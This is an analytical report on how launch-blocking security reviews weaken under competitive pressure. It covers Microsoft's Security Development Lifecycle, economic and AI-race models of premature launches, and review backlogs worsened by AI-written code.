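# How launch-blocking security reviews weaken under competitive pressure

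## What a launch-blocking security review is

A launch-blocking security review, which engineers often call a gate, is a check that a software product must pass before release, run by people who can stop the launch. Large software companies began adopting these reviews in the early 2000s, after a series of attacks spread across the internet through flaws in widely used products. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, now run comparable checks before they release a model. In both industries the review takes time, which matters most when a rival is close to shipping. The review can then weaken even while company policy still requires it, because the people who want to launch often outrank the people who want to wait.

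This report uses three software terms. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the software's makers did not intend, such as reading private data or taking over a machine. A patch is a change that repairs a flaw in software that has already been released. Continuous deployment means sending each small change to users as soon as it passes automated tests, often many times a day, instead of grouping changes into a few large releases.

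### The parts of the gate

An effective launch-blocking review starts with release criteria, the written conditions a product must meet before launch. In software, these often include a "bug bar", which sets how severe a known flaw can be before it blocks the launch. Reviewers need evidence to judge the product against these criteria, such as test results, design documents and a list of unfixed flaws. They also need independence from the team that built the product, and enough time to examine it and for the team to fix what they find.

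The other parts deal with disagreement. A gate needs a rule about who may grant an exception, which is permission to launch without meeting one of the criteria, and how long the exception lasts. It needs an escalation route, meaning a more senior person who decides when the reviewer and the product team cannot agree. It also needs the power to stop a launch until there is sign-off, which is a named person's recorded decision that the product meets the criteria. These parts depend on one another. A reviewer with two days and no test results can only guess, and a strict bug bar has little effect if the manager who owns the launch date also grants the exceptions.

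An advisory review can have all of these parts except the power to stop a launch. Its reviewers collect the same evidence and write up the same concerns, but the product team may ship anyway. The *Building Security In Maturity Model* (BSIMM), a long-running study in which assessors record participating companies' security practices, treats advisory and blocking review as separate practices. In its fifteenth edition, as reposted by SECURITM, a security group at the advisory stage may give an informed opinion on the test results "without trying to stop a project from moving forward". Companies often start with advisory review on purpose, so that teams learn the conditions before anyone enforces them.

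About a third of the companies with security checkpoints did not enforce them, according to the scorecard in Black Duck's *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)*. Assessors found checkpoints at 109 of 121 companies, but only 72 enforced them and tracked exceptions, and 69 required a security sign-off before release. Enforcement has been spreading. Black Duck's *BSIMM14 Report* (2023) listed it among that year's fastest-growing practices and credited automation. However, Black Duck sells security products, and the participants already use the model to manage a security programme, so the share of companies that enforce checkpoints is probably lower across the whole industry. The scorecard also doesn't show how many companies have ever held back a launch.

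### Why Microsoft built one

The best-documented early example of a launch-blocking review is Microsoft's Final Security Review. It originated in an email that Bill Gates, then chairman and chief software architect, sent to all full-time staff on 15 January 2002. In the memo, which The Register printed in full, Gates told employees that when they had to choose between adding features and resolving security issues, "we need to choose security". Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* traces the memo to Code Red, Nimda and "I Love You", malicious programs that had spread rapidly between computers.

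Windows Server 2003, an operating system for company servers, was the first big test. It was already in beta, when outside users try a nearly finished product, and some customers had begun to deploy it. Microsoft (2003) reported shortly before the release that it had ordered more than 11,000 Windows engineers to halt development and had spent ten weeks on security training, testing and analysis. Staff called this a security push. Half of the bugs they identified came from threat modelling, in which a team works out what an attacker might want from each component, how the attacker could reach it, and what protects it.

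Microsoft put the cost of the whole security effort on Windows Server 2003 at $200 million, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows Server 2003 Gets First Patch* (2003), and the release slipped by about a year. Few product teams would have volunteered for that, and the reviewers relied on the chairman's authority from the start. Lipner and Howard, two of the Microsoft managers who built the process, concede in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005) that the security pushes would have been much harder without active support from top management.

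The Secure Windows Initiative, a central team outside the product group, carried out the Final Security Review in late 2002 and early 2003, the last months before the release. Microsoft then turned the improvised effort into a standing process, the Security Development Lifecycle, which Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* dates to July 2004. *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (Naraine, 2005) reported Howard's estimate that the process was mandatory for about 90 percent of the products the company shipped.

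### What the reviewers examined

Lipner and Howard reduce the review to one question, whether the software is ready to deliver to customers from a security viewpoint. Microsoft's *Phase 5*, the release chapter of its 2012 guidance, gives the fullest description of how reviewers answered that question. Microsoft adapted the text from its internal rules and warned readers not to take it as the exact process behind every product, so it is better evidence of how the review was designed than of how it was carried out day to day.

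Microsoft set the criteria before each review by holding the product to the security requirements in force on the day its team registered. A slow project, however, could not ship under requirements more than a year out of date. Microsoft issued new requirements every six months, which let teams plan for them, but its security engineers could add one at any time in response to a new threat.

A security advisor from the central team followed the project from its beginning. The review could not start until the team had finished its earlier security milestones. The guidance was to schedule it four to six weeks before release, though Lipner and Howard had spoken of two to six months before the software was complete. The review could take from a few days to six weeks. The product team began by filling in a questionnaire that helped the reviewers find risky code. Howard's examples in *How Do They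 Do It?* include whether the component accepts connections from users who have not identified themselves and whether any of the code runs with full system privileges.

The advisor then checked whether the threat models were complete and up to date, and whether each known threat had a countermeasure. Reviewers next examined the security bugs that the team had deferred or rejected. This check is useful because a team under deadline pressure can clear its list by relabelling a flaw as harmless. They reread bugs marked "won't fix" to look for mislabelled security defects. They also validated the output of automated scanning tools and could order a team to run them again. For major products, they added penetration testing, in which specialists attack the software as an intruder would, and checked whether the new product shared flaws found in earlier versions or competitors' products.

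Lipner and Howard did not expect the review to find every remaining flaw. They argued that if the penetration test found many, the earlier stages had failed, and the team should redo that work instead of just patching those flaws and shipping.

The security review could block only the final release. Teams could release alpha and beta versions to the public without meeting the security requirements, though they still had to meet the privacy requirements.

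### Passed, passed with exceptions, escalated

A product passed if the team corrected every issue before release and the advisor certified that it met all the requirements.

A release passed with exceptions if some requirement remained unmet but the advisor and the team reached a compromise that the advisor found tolerable. The advisor recorded the exceptions and certified the rest, and the team was supposed to correct the logged problems in the next release. This outcome is hard to reconcile with another rule in the same chapter, that no release can pass with a known vulnerability of any severity from critical down to low. Read strictly, that rule meant the advisor and the team could compromise only on procedural requirements. But the chapter also provides for logging "security issues not addressed in the current release", so some products evidently shipped with known flaws.

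If the advisor and the team could not agree, the advisor could not approve the project, and the team could not release it without approval. The team then had to fix what it could or escalate to higher management. According to the guidance, such a team usually had a business justification for not complying. To escalate, the advisor and the team wrote a joint report describing the risk and the reasons, and sent it to the executive in charge of the business unit and the executive responsible for security and privacy across the company.

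Those executives could let the product ship, so the advisor could overrule the product team but not the company. A decent argument for this arrangement is that reviewers can be wrong, or can hold up an important product over a small flaw, so somebody has to be able to weigh one harm against the other. Escalation also makes a senior person decide with a written description of the danger in hand, which is more uncomfortable than compromising quietly. But the head of a business unit has a launch date and a revenue target, and the guidance contains no rule for when that executive and the security executive disagree. How strictly the review is enforced then depends on the priorities of the people at the top, which were unusually clear in 2002.

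Microsoft also planned for teams that tried to bypass the review. If a team falsely claimed that its product was exempt or had passed, or released it without sign-off, that counted as an immediate failure and went straight to the executives.

### Did it work?

Microsoft measured the results by counting security bulletins, the public notices it issues when it patches vulnerabilities. The clearest count is in Microsoft's own 2004 progress report, which compares Windows Server 2003 with its predecessor over the same number of days. Microsoft also compared SQL Server 2000 (a database) and Exchange 2000 (an email system) before and after updates that had gone through a security push.

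| Product | Period counted | Bulletins before | Bulletins after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server, then Windows Server 2003 (critical or important only) | First 320 days on the market | 40 | 9 | Microsoft |
| Windows 2000, then Windows Server 2003 | Not stated | 62 | 24 | Naraine |
| SQL Server 2000 | 15 months each side of the update | 13 | 3 | Microsoft |
| Exchange 2000 | 21 months each side of the update | 7 | 1 | Microsoft |

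The figures of 62 and 24 come from Naraine's news report on Lipner and Howard's paper. The paper says its Windows chart covers critical and important bulletins in the year after each release. That is hard to reconcile with the 320-day count, because Windows Server 2003 would have needed 15 more serious bulletins in the last 45 days of its first year. A longer period would explain the difference. The 320-day count is safer to use because its period is explicit. The fall is large on either count, at about 78 percent on the 320-day count and 61 percent on the figures Naraine reported.

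Microsoft counted the bulletins itself. Windows 2000 came out before the company introduced its four-level severity scale, so staff also re-rated that product's old bulletins. Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) defends the re-rating as an objective analysis under the rules used for Windows Server 2003. Using one scale for both products is fair, but the people who re-rated the bulletins had an interest in the result. Bulletin counts also depend on what outsiders find and report, so a product that fewer people have installed or attacked may look safer than it is.

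Lipner and Howard called it premature to make conclusive claims because the samples were small and the periods short, although their conclusion calls the process effective. Their figures also cannot isolate the effect of the final review, because Microsoft made many other changes between the two versions of Windows. It retrained its engineers, halted development for ten weeks, disabled or restricted more than 20 services by default, and completely redesigned the web server, which had a single bulletin in its first two years. The one effect Lipner and Howard credit specifically to the review is a significant change to the default settings with which Windows Server 2003 shipped. The figures therefore support the programme as a whole, including its enforced review, and they stop in the mid-2000s, long before the failures for which investigators later faulted Microsoft.

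### Erosion, and how an observer could see it

Erosion is the loss of a review's power to stop launches while the review still formally exists. The policy document stays the same and the meetings still take place, but products that the review would once have held back now ship.

How a review operates is easier to measure than the security of the product, and a weak review may do no visible damage for years, so security itself is a poor guide to whether the review is weakening. Bruce Schneier and Adam Shostack, responding to the Gates memo in Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002), pointed out that progress towards trustworthy software is much harder to measure than progress on speed or features.

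The obvious first measure of a review's power is how many launches it has blocked, but that number is misleading without the reviewers' findings. A review that never blocks a launch may have lost its power, or its reputation may lead teams to fix everything beforehand, as Lipner and Howard hoped. If reviewers keep reporting serious flaws and no launch date ever moves, the review's reputation does not explain the lack of blocked launches.

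An observer can learn more from how many exceptions the reviewers granted, how many had an end date, and what happened when that date came. Under Microsoft's guidance, the team should correct an excepted problem in the next release, so if the same exception appears in three releases in a row, the criterion no longer applies in practice. The US government's framework for secure software development, reproduced in Chainguard's *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Table, NIST SP 800-218*, calls for periodic review of all approved exceptions, which would reveal repeats.

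Review time is easy to record as the number of days between reviewers receiving a finished product and its launch, compared with how much they had to examine. Continuous deployment complicates this measure because there may be no single launch date. In Microsoft's current process, automated checks run whenever an engineer submits code, and new versions go out in widening "rings", first to the team that built them, then to all employees, then to volunteers and finally to everyone. When there is no single launch date, a better measure is how often someone overrides a failed check.

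A change in who signs off on releases can also show that the review is weakening. If security advisors used to sign most releases and executives now sign a growing share, more launches are going through over the reviewers' objections. If the product team signs, the company has moved to self-certification, in which the builders approve their own work. This shift can be small enough to go unnoticed. Lipner and Howard wanted a team independent of the developers to do the final review, whereas Microsoft's current description of its code checks asks for a reviewer other than the engineer who wrote the code, which allows the reviewer to be a teammate.

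## Why companies launch before the review is done

An executive who settles a dispute between a reviewer and a product team has to compare a delay with a danger. The sales department can put a price on the delay. The danger is a breach, a successful attack on the product or the data it holds, and it may never happen. A company that counts only its own profit will launch before the review is finished when

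c × d > Δp × s × L

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| c | Profit the company loses per day of delay | $2 million |
| d | Days needed to finish the review and fix what it finds | 30 |
| Δp | Cut in the probability of a serious breach from finishing the review | 0.05 |
| s | Share of the loss that the company itself bears | 0.3 |
| L | Total loss to everyone if the breach happens | $2 billion |

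A company can launch before the review is done even when nobody is careless or badly informed, because it bears only part of the expected losses. If waiting would cost a company $60 million and finishing the review would save it $30 million in expected losses, it launches. But the expected loss to everyone is $100 million, and the other $70 million falls on customers and on strangers whose data the company holds.

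With these figures, the company would accept a delay of up to 15 days. It would wait the full 30 days only if it bore at least 60 percent of the loss. A fine or court award can therefore change the decision by raising s, the company's share of the loss.

The left side of the inequality also overstates society's loss from a delay. Some of the $2 million a day is profit on sales that go to a rival during the delay, so the rival gains what the company loses, and the customer still gets a product. If rivals gained $1.5 million of the $2 million, a 30-day delay would reduce the industry's total profit by only about $15 million. But a delay can also hurt customers. When Windows Server 2003 slipped by about a year, some of Microsoft's customers presumably spent that year on Windows 2000, which was much less secure.

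Δp is the least reliable term in any such calculation. A reviewer can list the flaws still open but can rarely tell whether finishing the review would cut the risk by five percentage points or by one. If the cut is only one point, the expected loss to everyone in the example falls to $20 million, and launching may well be the right decision. Even so, the launch side has an advantage in argument, because c comes from a sales forecast and Δp from a reviewer's judgement. The managers who decide also have their own promotion and pay to think about.

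### Why buyers do not correct it

Customers could change the result by paying more for products that had passed a full review. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson used the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market to explain why they usually don't. Half the cars are good and worth $3,000, half are bad and worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and once buyers notice that only bad cars are left, the price drops to $1,000. Similarly, software buyers can compare features, prices and launch dates, but they can't see whether anyone checked the threat models, so a company that spends an extra month on security has trouble charging for it.

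An independent certificate might solve this problem, but Anderson was sceptical of the main scheme of the time, the Common Criteria. The vendor chose and paid the evaluator, so it had a reason to look for one who would ask few questions. In the half-dozen or so disputed cases Anderson had worked on, the scheme never proved satisfactory. Disputed cases are a biased sample, but his argument about the vendor's incentive doesn't depend on them.

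Early market share makes c larger than a month's sales would suggest. Anderson pointed to three features of software markets:

- A product becomes more valuable as more people use it.
- The first copy is expensive to make, and later copies cost almost nothing.
- Customers find it costly to switch once they have trained staff and bought compatible products.

Software markets tend to end up with one dominant firm, so a company that launches a month late may lose customers it never wins back. Anderson argued that the attitude of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" was perfectly rational in many such markets. He also argued that a vendor still competing for the market has a reason to leave strict access controls out of a new operating system, because they make work harder for the outside developers it needs to write programs.

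Anderson was writing a few months before the Gates memo. Microsoft held its security push only after Windows had won its market, which fits his argument, but the attacks of 2001 explain the timing at least as well.

His best evidence on the loss share, s, comes from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof was on the customer and was almost impossible to meet. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security, because they spent the money more effectively. The comparison covers only four countries, but the result is what the inequality predicts when s changes and the technology stays roughly the same.

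### Sell first, fix later

A software company can ship a flaw and fix it later. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a firm that chooses when to release a product and how much to invest in patching it. An earlier release has more bugs, which the firm can pay to fix afterwards. Writing a patch costs about the same for a thousand customers as for ten million, because copying it is almost free. A larger market therefore lowers the cost of a patch per customer and gives the firm a stronger incentive to release a buggier product early. A carmaker doesn't get this saving, because a mechanic has to repair each recalled car.

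In the model from the journal version of *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006), a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This is probably because it can't charge customers for the full benefit of getting the product sooner, so it undervalues speed. The 2003 version adds a competitor. The firm whose product is worth more to customers then always releases earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first but more investment in patches. Its customers can still be better off, because they get the product sooner and better support afterwards.

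Without competition, companies would launch too late. Competition moves the launch earlier, and whether it moves it too early depends on how much harm the bugs do. An ordinary bug mostly annoys the buyer, who can weigh the crashes against the benefit of having the software early. A security flaw can hurt people who never bought the software, and attackers actively look for such flaws. The best release date is therefore probably later for a product with unexamined security flaws than for one with ordinary bugs.

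### The race model

The inequality treats c as fixed, but in practice the rival is making the same calculation, and each company's shortcut increases what the other loses by waiting. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this interaction for teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

"Racing to the Precipice" models a competition among n teams. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its project succeeds; otherwise it causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team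 succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, capability affects who wins much more than safety does, so a team gains little by dropping its precautions.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level slightly raises its chance of winning in proportion to 1/µ, and winning is worth more to it than losing by e times the safety level. It also raises the risk of disaster, but only in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance at a safety level of µ/(en), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. Below full safety, the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team expects to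 win less often and so gives less weight to the danger it adds.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, the enmity between teams. The leader therefore takes full precautions when its lead is large and almost none when a rival is close. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too.

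The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when enmity is at its maximum (e = 1):

| What teams know | µ = 2, two teams | µ = 2, five teams | µ = 10, two teams | µ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33.3% | 66.7% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 41.7% | 67.2% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is the middle row at µ = 10, where five teams are safer than two because all five are unlikely to be weak at once. Ignorance is the safest condition throughout, a result Armstrong and colleagues called surprising. Which of the other two conditions is more dangerous depends on µ and e.

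*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the race model gives every team a payoff of zero after a disaster. By contrast, a breach at a software company usually hurts that company more than its competitors, who may even pick up its customers. That should make software companies more careful than the teams in the model. But the software race rarely ends, so the temptation to cut the review returns with every release.

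### What later models change

In some later models, the risk falls on the team that takes it. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams compete over many development steps. Safe teams spend more and move more slowly, while an unsafe team risks a setback that becomes more likely the more often it cuts corners. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that an unsafe developer is found out and nobody adopts its product. This resembles a software market where buyers can sometimes see that a company skipped its review.

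People respond to such a risk less predictably than the models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups. Participants' general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either.

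In 2,888 decisions by 338 people, participants were more likely to play unsafe if their opponent had done so on the previous move. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those ahead, but this result was statistically weaker and held only in some versions of the analysis. The researchers looked for both patterns after their original predictions had failed, so the findings need a fresh test. Still, they suggest that a product manager may react more to a competitor's launch than to a reviewer's estimate of the danger.

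Theorists disagree about whether a large enough shared danger stops a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and if the leading firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. Pacing means that the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms may do either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds instead that players race however large the catastrophe is.

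Much of the disagreement is over how bad it is to finish second. In *Strategic Preemption*, actors who see coming second as an infinite loss remove their safeguards. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn less when a rival pulls ahead, but they stay in business. Their assumption is closer to most software markets, where a company that launches a database second can still find customers. It is less clear which assumption suits frontier AI.

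Fudenberg and Koh also qualify the finding that knowing a rival's progress is dangerous. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a lead before its rival responds, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. The teams in Armstrong's model choose once and can't react to each other, so learning that a rival is close only gives the leader a reason to drop precautions. When firms can respond to each other over time, the same knowledge lets each check that the other is still holding back.

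The inequality contains two separate reasons for launching too soon: c includes profit taken from rivals, and s leaves out most of the harm. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the equivalent effects in a model of three AI labs. Under a common rule, the labs accept another month of delay if it lowers the accumulated risk of catastrophe (strictly, the cumulative hazard) by at least 0.25 percent. A racing lab requires a reduction of 8.3 percent. Of this, 0.25 percentage points come from ordinary impatience, 0.5 from ignoring the danger to the other labs, and 7.5 from the chance to win a commercial prize that would otherwise go to a rival. The required reduction is 5.0 percent with two labs and 10.6 percent with four.

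These numbers illustrate a scenario and don't measure real labs. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would devote half their computing power to research, and the large share attributed to the contest partly reflects that choice. The interaction between the two forces is more informative. In the model, racing labs face a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 6 percent under a common rule. The probability falls to 12 percent if speed no longer helps a lab win the prize, or to 33 percent if each lab counts all the danger it creates. Either change removes most of the gap because a lab that ignores most of the danger gives too much weight to every gain from speed, including the prize.

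Gan also tested what happens if every lab must spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, up from 5 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 53.6 percent, a smaller drop than the extra safety work alone would produce, because the labs respond by racing harder.

### Does competition make vendors patch faster?

There is evidence that competition improves security. *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005) measured how long vendors took to patch known vulnerabilities. Pressure from vendors of similar products, whose responses customers could compare, brought patches forward by 52 days on average. The possibility that another vendor with the same flaw would patch first, and so reveal it to attackers, had a separate effect of about 24 days. Vendors with 10 percent higher sales also patched about 2.5 days sooner, as one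 would expect if a patch costs the same however many customers receive it. A later version of the work, *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010), again found that both direct rivals and vendors in other markets with the same flaw affected the time to patch.

Browser makers, by contrast, patched flaws about five days sooner when they had one competitor fewer, according to *The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017). The paper studied 586 cases between 2007 and 2016 in which a browser maker learned of a flaw and patched it, taking 100 days on average. A vendor that dominated the market was slower, however. Jo argues that makers compete on quality because browsers are free. In this account, a firm with fewer rivals can win a larger share of users by investing in security, but a firm with no rivals gains nothing from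 the investment.

Both findings can be true. Arora's team studied many kinds of software from 2000 to 2003 and included vendors in different markets that shared a flaw, while Jo counted the competitors within one unusual market. Jo's result also depends heavily on Microsoft, whose Internet Explorer accounted for 441 of the 586 cases. It is not enough to conclude that fewer competitors generally mean faster patches, and the earlier estimate of 52 days may not hold in every market either.

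Publicity has a more consistent effect. Jo found that patches arrived almost 50 days sooner when a flaw's details became public on the schedule set by the programme that reported it. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* found that disclosure raised the chance of a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times.

These studies all concern products already on sale, and none measures how thoroughly companies reviewed them before launch. The same rivalry can speed up patching and shorten the pre-launch review, because customers reward what they can see. They can tell when one vendor has fixed a published flaw and another hasn't, but not when a vendor has cancelled a penetration test to save two weeks.

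Good patching can weaken the case for a full review. Arora, Caulkins and Telang found that a firm can enter the market earlier if it invests more in patching. Suppose the company in the opening example patches so quickly that finishing the review would cut the probability of a breach by only 0.025, half the original figure. Its own expected saving from the review falls to $15 million, and the longest delay it will tolerate drops from 15 days to 7.5.

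Launching first and patching later works only if customers install the patch before attackers exploit the flaw. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which locked files and demanded payment, spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Its victims included hospitals in England. If an attacker has already copied a customer's data, a patch can't get it back.

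## Less time to review more code

The number of days a review needs, d in the earlier inequality, depends on how much work reviewers receive and how carefully they look. Over the past twenty years, software companies have moved from one large release every few years to many small ones, sometimes several a day. More recently, AI tools have multiplied the amount of code developers submit.

### How Microsoft's review period changed

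In Lipner and Howard's 2005 paper, the Final Security Review was to start two to six months before the software was complete. In Microsoft's 2012 guidance, it was to start four to six weeks before release. In 2024, Microsoft described measuring security continuously for services that ship daily or several times a day. It mentioned the final review only as a great advance for its time, when products came out every two to three years.

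An intermediate step was SDL-Agile, a version of the Security Development Lifecycle for teams that work in sprints, short periods of development that can each end in a release. Some of these teams released every week, and Microsoft's *Melding the Agile and SDL Worlds* concedes that they didn't have time to complete every security requirement for every release. Microsoft's *SDL-Agile Requirements* therefore sorted the requirements by how often a team had to meet them:

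- Every-sprint requirements, such as running analysis tools and threat modelling new features, had to be complete before any release.
- Bucket requirements came in three groups: verification, design review and planning. A team completed one task of its choice from each group per sprint, and could leave no task undone for more than six months.
- One-time requirements, such as choosing a security advisor, had a grace period of a month to a year.

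One of the bucket tasks was file fuzz testing, or feeding a program malformed files to see whether it breaks. A team on two-week sprints could make about a dozen releases between fuzz tests. Microsoft acknowledged that teams could "temporarily skip some SDL requirements for some releases".

The final review was now a checklist at the end of every sprint, according to a conference presentation by Coblentz (2010). The reviewer confirmed that the team had completed the right tasks and missed no deadlines. Lipner and Howard's reviewers had to answer the broader question of whether the software was ready for customers.

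This history does not prove that reviews weakened. The operator of an online service can fix a flaw for everyone at once, whereas a flaw in boxed software stays on a customer's computer until the customer installs a patch. Each release of an online service is also much smaller, so there is less to review. In Visual Studio Magazine's *Q&A* (2009), Microsoft's Bryan Sullivan insisted that the company had restructured the requirements for agile teams without removing any. SDL-Agile was stricter than the older process in one respect, because its every-sprint requirements also applied to alpha and beta versions. Teams on long projects might also do a task five or six times when the older process required it once.

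Microsoft's priorities seem to have changed, though. In 2002 it halted Windows development for ten weeks to work on security. Under SDL-Agile, it chose not to require even one sprint devoted to security because, according to Microsoft's *Appendix T*, a guiding principle was to keep security work from significantly slowing feature delivery.

### What happens when reviewers fall behind

A simple queue shows why a review team can seem to be coping until shortly before it is overwhelmed. Suppose requests arrive at irregular times and some take much longer to review than others. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from a request's arrival to the reviewers' decision is

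1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If the team can complete 10 reviews a week, the results are:

| Requests per week | Average time to a decision | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 weeks | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 weeks | 4 |
| 9 | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 10 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

An increase from 8 requests a week to 9.5 adds only 19 percent to the work, but each product team waits four times as long. The company in the earlier example would accept a delay of up to 15 days. The average wait is 14 days at 9.5 requests a week and more than 17 at 9.6, so a tiny increase in workload could lead the company to launch without finishing the review.

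Adding capacity near the limit has an equally large effect. At 9.5 requests a week, raising capacity from 10 reviews a week to 11 cuts the wait from two weeks to less than five days. But experienced security reviewers are hard to hire quickly, and every day of delay does visible harm, so the easiest response in the short run is to review less.

One way is to review only a random sample of requests. If 20 requests arrive each week and the team picks 8 at random, the average wait returns to half a week, but a given dangerous launch has a 60 percent chance of avoiding review. Sampling is useful for estimating how often teams make mistakes, but it can't reliably stop a specific one.

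Another response is to create a faster review process for changes classified as low-risk. This makes sense if the classification is reliable, since a new button colour doesn't need a penetration test. But a product team that classifies its own work has a reason to call it low-risk.

Companies can also let automated checks warn developers without blocking the release. Scanners raise false alarms, and a blocking check that is often wrong holds up good code and annoys developers. But if a check only warns, a developer with a deadline can ignore a true warning as easily as a false one.

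Finally, reviewers can look only at what has changed. Under Microsoft's *Applying SDL Tasks to Sprints*, teams had to threat model only the features they were adding or changing in the current sprint. This avoids much repeated work, but it can miss a flaw in old code that a new feature exposes to attackers. Lipner and Howard valued the security push partly because it let engineers examine older code that nobody had modified.

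### AI-written code

AI coding tools have increased the number of code changes submitted for review much faster than companies have added reviewers. Most of the measurements are of pull requests, proposed changes that a colleague usually has to approve before they become part of the product. This approval is not a launch-blocking security review, but under continuous deployment it may be the last time a person looks at the code before customers use it.

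*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company as AI's share of its pull requests grew to about 90 percent. Volume rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of developers acting as reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each roughly doubled. If review capacity had grown in proportion to the number of reviewers, any team whose reviewers were previously busy more than 48 percent of the time would now have a backlog that keeps growing.

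The company avoided that partly by changing the review. The median reviewer still wrote comments in only about three reviews a month, which suggests that a growing share of changes went through without comment. Late in the study, the company began using AI review and automatic approval on pull requests, which shortened the wait for many of them. According to the study, the share of changes merged into the product is then a poor measure of their quality, because the approval process has changed. Reverted changes and follow-up fixes are better evidence of quality.

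*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a larger dataset, 2025 figures on more than 10,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 percent more pull requests, and the average size of a pull request grew by 154 percent. Together, these increases imply about five times as much code to review, while completed tasks rose by 21 percent. Review time rose by 91 percent and bug counts by 9 percent. Teams that use AI heavily may also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI, so AI may not explain all of these changes.

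In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8 percent of the developers surveyed said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 57.7 percent called the increase moderate or significant.

One way to keep up is to have AI do some of the reviewing. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 82 percent of 2,590 respondents had personally used AI for review. The survey did not support the idea that using AI eliminates the difficulty of keeping up. The tools may still help, since overloaded reviewers may be the most likely to adopt them.

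Adding an AI reviewer can also increase the number of requests a team receives. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) examined software projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer and found that pull requests from people then rose by about 8 percent and those from bots by about 5 percent. If a team that can review 10 requests a week goes from receiving 9.5 to receiving 8 percent more, it will get about 10.3 a week, which is more than it can finish. The AI reviewer would have to raise the team's capacity by nearly 8 percent to keep the wait at two weeks.

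It is harder to tell whether AI-written code is more dangerous line for line. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a finding by Wessling, of the code-scanning company Veracode, that 45 percent of AI-generated samples failed security tests, with no improvement in newer or larger models. It also cites a scan of 7,703 AI-attributed files in public projects, which found at least one weakness in 12.1 percent of them, with the highest rates in Python. Tests like Wessling's usually set tasks that invite a particular mistake, so 12.1 percent is probably closer to the rate in everyday work. Neither rate shows whether human programmers would have done better, and the models have improved a lot since 2025.

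Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) cites a worse result from the company's 2025 tests: an 86 percent failure rate on cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another user's browser. But Veracode says it has no definitive measure of AI's effect on the software it scans, because developers don't label the code that AI wrote.

The best evidence on the other side is *The Quiet Contributions* (2026), a study of AI agents' "silent" pull requests, which projects accepted or rejected without discussion. Of these, 98.53 percent caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities. This is reassuring about the typical change, but undiscussed changes may be unusually simple, and a change that fixes one flaw and introduces another also counts as no net change. The study also found that a change's effect on vulnerabilities made no difference to whether the project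 accepted it. If that holds more widely, human approval of small AI-written changes does little to filter out the harmful ones.

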